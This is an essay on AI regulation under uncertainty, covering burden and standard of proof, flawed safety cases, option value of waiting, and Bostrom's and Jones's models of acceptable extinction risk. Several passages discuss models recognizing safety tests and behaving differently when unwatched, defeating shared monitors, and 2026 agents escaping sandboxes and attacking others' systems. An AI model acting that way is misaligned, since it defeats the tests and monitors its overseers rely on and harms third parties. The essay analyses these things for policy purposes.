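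*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) analyzes how strong evidence should be in different kinds of legal decision. In one kind, which resembles AI licensing, a tribunal must permit or prohibit future conduct without being sure whether it is harmful or benign. If the tribunal prohibits slightly more readily, it stops a few more harmful acts but also a few more benign ones. It should keep becoming stricter until the additional harm prevented no longer exceeds the additional benefit lost. That point depends on how common harmful acts are among those proposed, how well the evidence distinguishes them from benign ones, and how large a loss each kind of mistake causes.

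Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, where an examiner should be much surer about somebody who will drive a truck full of hazardous substances than about an ordinary motorist. Under the usual standard in American civil courts, the more probable side wins, regardless of how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. A regulator who used this standard for AI would have to allow a system with a 49 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

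The threshold also determines how good a safety test has to be. Suppose 1 in 100 submitted models is dangerous and safe models always pass the test. If the regulator accepts at most a 0.1 percent chance that a passing model is dangerous, the test can miss about 1 in 10 dangerous models. If the limit is 0.001 percent, it can miss only about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of recognizing the test and behaving well. A pass then lowers the chance of danger from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, which exceeds both limits. Repeating the test won't help much if a model that recognized it once will recognize it again.

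### Why the developer should carry the burden

These calculations don't determine who has to provide the evidence. One rule might require the developer to show that the risk is below 0.1 percent, and another the regulator to show that it is above 0.1 percent. If the regulator can settle on a single probability, both rules lead to the same decision except in an exact tie. Kaplow makes this point in a footnote, saying that the default doesn't matter to the analysis of regulating future conduct. The rules can lead to different decisions when the evidence is too poor to settle on a figure, or when nobody has collected any. Unequal losses are therefore enough to set a strict standard of proof, but the third step of the reply needs a further reason.

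Writers often fail to separate the burden of proof from the standard of proof. *Inductive Risk* quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wants scientists to weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". In the terms used here, that is mostly advice about standards. Price argues that when some errors are worse than others, the burdens of proof should be unequal too, and gives the example of criminal trials, where the burden falls on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. But a criminal trial also has a very high standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a legislature could choose the burden and the standard separately for AI. It could put the burden on the regulator and still guard against catastrophe by letting the regulator block any system that it can show has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one.

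A better reason for putting the burden on the developer is that the developer has the information. The best-known statement of this idea is in Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1995). New Zealand had asked the court that year to reopen a 1974 case about French nuclear testing in the Pacific. Weeramantry observed that someone who complains of a threat of irreversible environmental damage may have difficulty proving it, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the necessary information. New Zealand had given the court what material it could, but France had the actual data. New Zealand had offered to accept a ruling that France must first carry out an environmental impact assessment. Weeramantry thought this fair, since an assessment that confirmed France's assurances would have defeated New Zealand's claim.

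According to the UN's *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3, with Weeramantry dissenting. It held that only new tests in the atmosphere would have affected the basis of the 1974 judgment, so it did not have to decide whether he was right about information. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the court did address the burden of proof, and said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse it.

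Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply Weeramantry's reasoning to AI. They think it logical to transfer the burden of proof to developers, who should fully understand the threat from their products before putting them on the market. They concede that reading the precautionary principle as a reversal of the burden does not yet have enough international support, though they find some precedents. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, for example, required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report scientific studies showing that this would do no harm. The paper's proposal is weak in requiring a product's adverse effects to be "fully understood", because few complex products could meet that standard. The argument from information justifies making the developer produce evidence, but it does not show how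 much evidence should be enough.

AI developers know more about their systems than outsiders do. Outsiders couldn't have known about most of OpenAI's incidents of 2026 until the company disclosed them. But the comparison with France is imperfect. France presumably knew a good deal about the rock under its test sites, whereas AI labs don't yet know how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so they can't disclose it. The case for putting the burden of proof on developers for such questions is that they are in the best position to find the answers, since they have the models, the computing power and most of the researchers.

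A critic could answer that a law might give the regulator access to the developer's records and models without shifting the burden of proof. That would work for facts the developer already has, but it would do less to make anyone look for new ones, because a developer that can release despite uncertainty gains little from research that might reveal a problem. Requiring proof of safety before release gives the developer a strong reason to do that research. It also gives the developer a reason to present the results favorably, so someone else still has to check them.

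Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that ordinary incentives to make products safe are weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, much as airline passengers can't judge aviation software. Some of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. And if being first brings an advantage, developers who spend time on safety risk losing it.

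The threshold formula shows roughly how large the effect could be. In Ball's example, a pandemic does $100 trillion of damage. Suppose the model responsible would otherwise have been worth $100 billion, all of it going to the company, and the whole company is worth $1 trillion. For society, releasing the model is worth the risk only if the chance of the pandemic is below about 0.1 percent. The company can lose at most its $1 trillion, so if it considered only its own money, it would accept a risk of up to about 9 percent. Askell and colleagues stress that real companies also care about things other than profit. Still, the gap is wide enough that the company's own judgment should not settle the matter, and it seems fair to require whoever wants to impose the risk to convince someone who does not profit from it.

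### When the loss has no limit

As L grows, the limit B / (B + L) shrinks toward zero, and with an infinite loss it reaches zero. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept this result for a narrow class of harms they call ruin, in which a whole system fails and cannot recover. They compare it to a gambler who has lost his entire fortune and can't return to the game. They treat a harm that lasts forever as infinite and all gains as finite, so no gain can outweigh a genuine chance of ruin. Where humanity or the biosphere faces ruin, they want whoever proposes an action to show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe. For harms that stay local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

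They also make an argument that does not need infinities. Somebody who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin will probably survive, but whatever made the risk seem reasonable once will make it seem reasonable again. After 10,000 such risks, the probability of ruin is about 63 percent, and it keeps rising toward certainty. This is a good argument against judging each AI model separately, but it assumes that the risk stays roughly constant. If each model carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 1 in 5,000, however many models companies released. So a regulator needs to know whether the risk per model is falling, and how fast.

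Taleb and colleagues also answer those who distrust predictions of disaster because nobody understands the system well enough to predict anything. Greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes, both good and bad, more likely, and an extremely good outcome can't compensate people who have not survived. Someone skeptical of all forecasts about advanced AI therefore has a reason to be more careful with it.

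Treating the loss as infinite causes more problems than it solves. A careful lab with a one in a billion chance of causing extinction would have the same expected loss as a reckless lab with an even chance, because any nonzero chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. Blocking AI might also contribute to extinction, perhaps by leaving people without a defense against an engineered pandemic. Both choices would then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation would give no answer. It is also unclear why gains must be finite, since if a permanent harm is infinite because it lasts forever, a permanent cure for a disease should be infinite too. A very large but finite L avoids these problems and still gives a very strict limit.

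Taleb and colleagues distrust protective measures that add something new to a system, because the addition may create further risks. They prefer to remove the source of the threat. Supporters of prior approval may not welcome the implication that it would be safer not to train a dangerous AI system at all than to have a single worldwide consortium train it, as Miotti proposes.

### When nobody knows the probability

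A regulator who has a good estimate of L may still have no usable value for p. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe run from 0.01 percent to over 90 percent. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for taking precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians delay precautions without good reason because the costs come at once and the benefits much later. And people can assign probabilities to some dangers (risk) but not to others (uncertainty).

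Mistakes by the public and by politicians lead people to underrate L, so they are reasons to apply the threshold formula properly. Only uncertainty is a reason to use a different rule. Druzin and colleagues report that in *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can determine, but even then wants regulators to achieve it by the least costly means.

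*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two ways of justifying such a policy. The first, aversion to ambiguity, holds that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable. Suppose the loss is 100 times the benefit, so the highest acceptable risk is about 1 percent, and credible estimates of the risk range from almost zero to 1.5 percent. A regulator who uses the midpoint, about 0.75 percent, allows the system, while one who is averse to ambiguity uses 1.5 percent and blocks it. The second justification is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known, which amounts to increasing L.

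A drawback of aversion to ambiguity is that the most alarmed forecaster decides the policy. With the published estimates for AI, the regulator would have to act on Tegmark's figure of over 90 percent. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting worst-case reasoning to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, not merely imagined.

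Advanced AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Reliable probabilities are plainly missing, and hardly anyone could accept extinction or a permanent loss of control, though Ball would dispute that extinction is realistic. The condition about gains is even harder to meet. Tegmark thinks controllable AI tools would provide most of what people want. If he's right, they should care little about what superintelligence might add. But someone with a fatal disease that only a more capable system could cure in time would care a great deal. Gardiner's conditions therefore don't remove the need to estimate B.

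*There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single decision rule or formula can capture precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about it better. For AI, that would favor a set of specific safeguards over one general test that every system has to pass.

### Whether tiny probabilities would forbid everything

In 2002, before his paper on irreversibility, Manson raised a well-known objection to worst-case reasoning. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the precaution, because one can always imagine the precaution leading to catastrophe in the long run. Worst-case reasoning then forbids every option, including doing nothing.

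Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer a similar worry, that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would end the world. Because there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel. Price accepts that tiny probabilities pose a real problem in general and would rely on experts to say which dangers are worth considering. He does not think the problem arises for AI, where the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

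These replies work against invented dangers. They don't dispose of the possibility that blocking AI would lead to catastrophe by a plausible route, such as the undefended pandemic, and here the threshold formula needs a correction. Suppose that blocking the system carries a probability q of a loss as large as L. Allowing it is then better if

p < (B + qL) / (B + L)

which, when L is much larger than B, raises the old limit by about q. With L at 100,000 times B and q at 0.01 percent, the limit rises from 0.001 percent to about 0.011 percent, and the risk of 0.01 percent that failed before now passes. When L is very large, a comparison of the two catastrophes decides nearly everything and the ordinary benefits hardly matter. Supporters of the reply therefore have to show that waiting is much less likely than building to end in disaster. It is not enough for them to show that a disaster from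 building would be very bad.

Another difficulty, which the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck described in 2015, is that a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Preventing each one takes a share of the society's income, which leaves it poorer and makes the next sacrifice more painful. Preventing any one of them might be worth the cost if it were the only threat, even if preventing all of them would not be. An analysis of AI alone can therefore make a strict rule seem better than it is.

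This is a reason to compare precautions, and precautions against AI could rank high if the danger is as great as AI's critics think. The comparison also depends on what each precaution uses up. A halt to frontier development would deprive people of future benefits, but it would also free engineers, chips and electricity, some of which could go to preventing other catastrophes. However, if AI would have helped prevent pandemics, a halt would make them harder to prevent.

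### What a safety argument can show

Suppose that a developer has accepted the burden of proof and submits a safety case which puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues explain why the regulator should not adopt that figure. One in a billion is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

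P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The developer has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The rest of the formula covers the case where the argument is flawed. In their example, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is one is also 1 in 1,000. The true risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If both chances are 1 percent, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, even if a sound version of the argument would rule out catastrophe.

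Such flaws are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal examined papers as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though such errors can kill.

Their main case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven, physicists examined whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, far larger than the reported risk. The reasoning did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural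 collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who later debated Ball, pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held, but the experts had relied on a flawed argument without noticing.

The space shuttle is a less reassuring case. Price recalls that NASA's managers told the commission investigating the loss of Challenger that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster. The managers' figure is also the one that Wasil and colleagues suggest for AI systems that escape human control.

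If a regulator limits the risk of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000, the chance that a safety case is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, must be below that limit. A weak model may meet it. Its safety case might have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, but if the risk of catastrophe would then be only one in a million, the product is 1 in 20 million. A system that might well take control if its safeguards failed needs a much more reliable safety case. If a flawed argument would leave a 10 percent risk, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 10,000, well under the error rates that Ord and colleagues found in ordinary science. A single safety argument could not credibly be that reliable, however good it looked.

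Several independent arguments can give more assurance than one. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. It argued that black holes would decay, that any that didn't decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if they survived and lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on that study, spoke in a lecture of probabilities below 10^-40. Even three good arguments can't justify a number that small, because the chance that all three are wrong is vastly larger.

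AI developers would find it hard to make their safety arguments independent. Behavioral tests, monitoring of a model's written reasoning and trials on smaller models can all fail together if a capable model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. If such a shared failure has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe when it does, the total risk is at least 1 in 2,000, however many tests of the same kind the developer adds. A different kind of safeguard, such as keeping the model off the internet, would reduce the risk more than a hundred further tests would, if it still works when the model is trying to defeat it.

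The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones, so Tegmark's calculation that oversight would fail 92 percent of the time should be adjusted for such doubt, as a developer's safety case should. They also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that regulators should take reported figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example would still rise to about one in ten million.

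Very strict numerical thresholds are therefore hard to use for the most capable systems. A regulator could keep a limit of 1 in 100,000 and find that no honest developer can show its system meets it, or could accept estimates that are only as reliable as the arguments behind them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad plausible range and give no clear line. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, with adequate margins. Such margins can compensate for modest measurement errors but not for a flawed argument behind the estimate.

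Ord and colleagues suggest ways to find such errors. Other people can repeat the calculations independently, and a team of devil's advocates can try to demonstrate the danger that the first team ruled out. If the argument also predicts the rate of smaller failures, that prediction can be compared with what happens. AI developers could already do this by stating in advance how often they expect their agents to escape their sandboxes. Several unexpected escapes in one summer would then be strong evidence against a developer's safety case, long before a catastrophe.

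## What waiting gains and what a halt costs

The fourth step of the irreversibility reply is that if no developer can show safety, people should wait rather than lower the standard. Waiting makes sense if people use the time to learn something useful or make the technology safer, and if what they gain outweighs what they lose by delaying. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to compare these gains and losses for decisions about developing wild land.

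### The value of keeping the choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a natural area without knowing how much people will later value it. The planner can postpone development but can't undo it. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner with no special aversion to risk should hold back somewhat, because better information may improve a choice that is still open. The same year, Claude Henry showed that someone who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results follow from counting option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

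Suppose a new AI system would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is not, with a 0.5 percent chance that it is unsafe. Building it now is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or 4.95. By the threshold formula, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 percent, so a regulator who considered only today's decision would allow the system.

Now let the regulator wait for one period, which makes everything that follows worth 90 percent as much. If the wait settles whether the system is safe, people build it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.995 × 10, or 8.96. If the wait teaches nothing, they face the same gamble later, worth 0.9 × 4.95, or 4.46. With a chance s of settling the question, waiting is better than building now if

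8.96s + 4.46(1 − s) > 4.95

which holds once s is above about 11 percent. Waiting can also pay if nobody settles the question but researchers make the system safer. If they halve the risk, building later is worth 6.73.

The result depends a good deal on the size of the risk. At 2 percent, building now has a negative value and the regulator should refuse anyway, so waiting loses nothing and any chance of learning is a gain. Below about 0.1 percent, building at once is better than even a wait that is certain to settle the question, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is smaller than the loss from delay. Ball's 0.01 percent is in that range. To persuade him that waiting could be worthwhile at that risk, someone would have to show that the catastrophe is more than 1,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, rather than 100 times as in the example.

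If people can learn only by building, however, waiting teaches nothing and is worse than building at once. But the regulator could allow a small trial. If the trial settles the question and its failure would do only a tenth of the full damage, the trial is worth nearly as much as a wait that settles it, even without counting what the trial earns. If its failure would do the full damage, the trial is the worst choice.

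| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 4.95 |
| Wait, and settle the question | 8.96 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 4.46 |
| Run a trial that risks a tenth of the loss | 8.46 |
| Run a trial that risks the whole loss | 3.96 |

The claim that researchers learn mainly by building therefore supports running trials that can fail safely, but not building a system whose first failure could do too much harm to allow another attempt.

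### Whether people learn by waiting or by building

Economists who have modeled the spread of AI disagree mainly about how people learn about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge comes with time. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched then cannot switch back. They start with a 20 percent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without one slightly lowers the estimated chance that it will happen. That chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40.

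Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption is slower in the second case because a more powerful technology also does more damage in the model, and because a short delay gives up only a small part of the total benefit when output is growing quickly.

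Acemoglu and Lensman's model is better evidence for slow deployment than for a halt in development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so a society that waits still gets the improved version later. A rule that stopped training would stop much of the improvement. Acemoglu and Lensman also measure harm in lost output, and they note that their way of weighing it against consumption may not hold for existential risk.

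Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real use, and concludes that faster adoption is then generally better because the harms come to light sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess before products reach the market.

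Gans's assumption seems right for those harms. A school that finds its pupils learning less can change how it uses AI, though perhaps not easily. The assumption is much less attractive for a permanent loss of control, where the real use through which people learn about the harm may also cause it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) accepts that some consequences of AI will probably be hard to reverse, and proposes small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

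Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, set out a formal rule of this sort. The regulator first decides whether an algorithm can be released immediately or needs a sandbox experiment, then uses the results to release or withdraw it. They find that this rule achieves the best outcome for society and that taxing the harm does not, because developers have different beliefs about the risk, which the regulator cannot observe. The second stage requires that the regulator can still withdraw the algorithm, which is impossible once somebody has copied the model's weights.

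People can also learn in both ways at once. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) describe a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and wants, is a speed limit. It caps how far the firm can scale in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A firm that goes slower than the cap does society no harm, because it is keener to proceed than society is and probably holds back only when it has reason to expect bad news. They also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would still want to follow at every later stage without having promised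 to.

This result is compatible with a temporary halt, because the cap could be zero for a while. But the regulator has to keep revising the cap, and nobody can gradually relax a rule like the Statement on Superintelligence, which forbids development until there is broad scientific consensus. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that a dangerous technology does little damage at a small scale, and the trial in the example above was worth running only under the same assumption.

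How much people learn during a wait depends on how hard they try. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark estimated that the leading AI companies spend about 1 percent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on safety and clinical trials. He expected that requiring proof of safety would change this, because the first company to provide it would make a lot of money. If he is right, the requirement could raise the chance that waiting settles the question. It could also lower that chance if investors decided that nobody would ever meet the requirement and stopped funding the research.

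### How much risk the benefits could justify

The example assumed a benefit of 10 and a loss of 1,000. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives the trade-off from how people value money and life. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a limit, however much people consume.

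In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent annual risk of human extinction. Jones says the risk figures are invented. An average American values a year of life at about six years' worth of consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. People should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With log utility this takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2 they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent, and with γ at 3 after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should not start in any of the three cases.

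In the second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting if AI only raises growth to 10 percent, and again if it also halves mortality, which raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
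| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Once well-being has a ceiling, longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. Even immediate infinite consumption would raise it only from 1.9 percent to 2.6 percent. Halving mortality raises it to 26.5 percent, because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction both reduce people's chance of dying, so people can trade one directly for the other. Caring more about the distant future does not necessarily make people more cautious. In a variant with infinite consumption and less discounting of the future, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 falls to 3.1 percent without longer lives but rises to 91 percent with them, since so many future people would enjoy them.

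Even the lowest figure in the table is 1,900 times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control. But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, and the risk worth accepting to avoid a delay is much smaller. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk, with the cutoffs applied once the risk can't go any lower. In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is far worse, and Jones notes that their view could justify more caution.

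### The deaths that a delay would allow

A halt also does permanent harm if people die whom AI would have saved. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive.

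If AI would have prevented a tenth of these deaths, a one-year halt would lead to about 6 million more deaths. On average, the halt would still prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, the halt would have to lower the risk by about 0.76 points. These are large numbers of deaths, but the reductions in risk that would outweigh them are small compared with most published estimates of that risk.

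Bostrom is less willing to wait. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. His argument is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. These people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but he supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give people more expected years than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

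The 97 percent figure has the same limitation as Jones's cutoffs, since few people propose never. Bostrom therefore also models the best time to launch, with safety work lowering the risk each year. It follows from his equations that people should keep waiting as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should launch when it reaches about 19 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent that takes around eight months, and from 50 percent around nine years. If safety work halves the risk every year, they should hold out for about 3 percent, which takes two and a half years from a start of 20 percent and four years from 50 percent. If safety barely improves, they should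 launch at once unless the initial risk is extreme, because waiting gains them so little.

Bostrom then finds that the best delay is longer if people discount future years of life or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if quality of life improves after the launch. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. In most versions of his model, the best delay is still a few years at most. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances, even though he was 58 when he wrote it. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

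The short delays in Bostrom's model depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. The actual rate is 0.76 percent. A person with 40 years left is quite unlikely to die next year, so a short wait does less harm than the model implies. With the actual rate, and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to around 6 percent instead of 19 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay is then roughly ten years instead of eight months. So even someone who cares only about existing people, and who expects superintelligence to give each of them 1,400 years of life, could reasonably favor a long wait.

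Bostrom thinks a pause would help most once the finished system exists, because he expects researchers to make safety progress fastest when they can study that system under constraints. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This is a version of learning by building, and it depends on the finished system staying confined. Several of OpenAI's agents did not stay confined in 2026, while they were still in training or testing.

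In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom applied an impersonal standard, which counts possible future people as much as existing ones. He argued that the universe's resources could support enormous numbers of people for billions of years, so a long delay would waste a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction would waste all of it. On this view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. In the 2026 model, the same reduction justifies a delay of about five months when the risk is already low.

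The two papers are consistent because they consider different groups of people, and the earlier one noted that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting standard is correct. He added in a note to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgment would have to consider other important factors. But the gap between five months and 10 million years is so wide that someone who gives future generations even modest weight will probably favor a long delay, provided that it reduces the risk.

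Tegmark replies to the argument from lost lives that controllable AI tools would still supply most of the benefits. He thinks self-driving cars alone could soon save more than a million lives a year. In the two-period example, the delay reduced the value by 10 percent. If tools supplied four fifths of what people would otherwise miss, the loss would be only 2 percent, and the chance of settling the question needed to justify waiting would fall from 11 percent to 2 percent.

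Ball doubts that a law could separate the tools from the systems Tegmark wants to delay. He thinks many legal definitions of superintelligence would also forbid beneficial systems, such as one he expects to largely solve mathematics by about 2030. This question matters more given Jones's results, because so much of the value in them comes from longer lives. A halt on superintelligence would give up fairly little of that value if controllable tools can find the cures, but much more if only a more general system can.

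### Costs that could outlast the halt

Another reply is that a halt, assuming it eventually ends, only delays the benefits of AI, whereas extinction is permanent. After a five-year halt, people would get those benefits five years late. Those who die in the meantime would never get them, but the total loss would still be limited.

Bostrom lists several ways a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. Whenever the launch date arrives, people might prefer to put it off a little longer, which he compares to a swimmer who always balks at getting into cold water. The decision-makers might also always be people who are neither old nor sick and face little personal risk from waiting. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but not if a single international body controlled the timing.

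Even a halt that ends on time may have lasting effects. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains frontier models, capability could jump suddenly when training resumes, and nobody would have experience with intermediate systems to prepare them. Enforcing the halt might require a strong apparatus of control, which Bostrom worries could push society toward totalitarianism. He presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate their probabilities.

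Ball thinks regulators find it hard to undo their own early assumptions. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose trials measure a drug's average effect across a large population. That made sense when people thought a disease was the same in every patient. Scientists now think that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's and may need its own treatment, but the economics of drug development have grown up around large trials, and many organizations depend on them. Ball argues that a regime for AI would similarly write today's guesses about the technology into law, when those guesses are probably wrong, though he does not want to abolish drug testing. He also worries that licensing might make tyranny more likely, and he fears that more than China taking the technological lead.

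Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of fast.ai, used the argument from irreversibility against regulation. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he warned that the effects of regulating model development might be "impossible to undo", so legislators should be extremely careful. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, so regulators would let the public use powerful models only through restricted services. People inside a few licensed companies would keep full access and could use it to build the next models faster than anybody else. If AI became powerful enough to be a catastrophic danger, it would also make those companies more powerful than any state, and a licensing board might be the most powerful group in the world. Howard recommended regulating what people use AI for, and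 spreading access widely so that more people can help with defense.

This is a serious objection to licensing. It is weaker against a halt that binds everyone, because then nobody, inside or outside a company, has the stronger model. It is serious again if the halt exempts an official consortium or the military. Bostrom expects a national security exemption to move AI work toward destructive uses and away from public oversight.

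Later events have also weakened part of Howard's argument. He held that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. By 2026 developers were running models as agents during training and testing, and some of those agents attacked other people's systems. Defenders of his view could call this a form of use, but then regulating use would have to cover what happens inside the lab.

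Regulation is easier to reverse than loss of control of AI. A legislature can repeal a statute, however reluctantly, as long as it keeps its power, and the citizens who suffer from a bad rule are still there to complain about it. The danger that Ball and Howard describe becomes comparable to losing control of AI only if regulation produces rulers whom nobody can remove. That possibility is a reason to prefer rules that expire unless legislators renew them and that give no one a monopoly, but it does not by itself show that waiting is as dangerous as building.

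### If only one country stops

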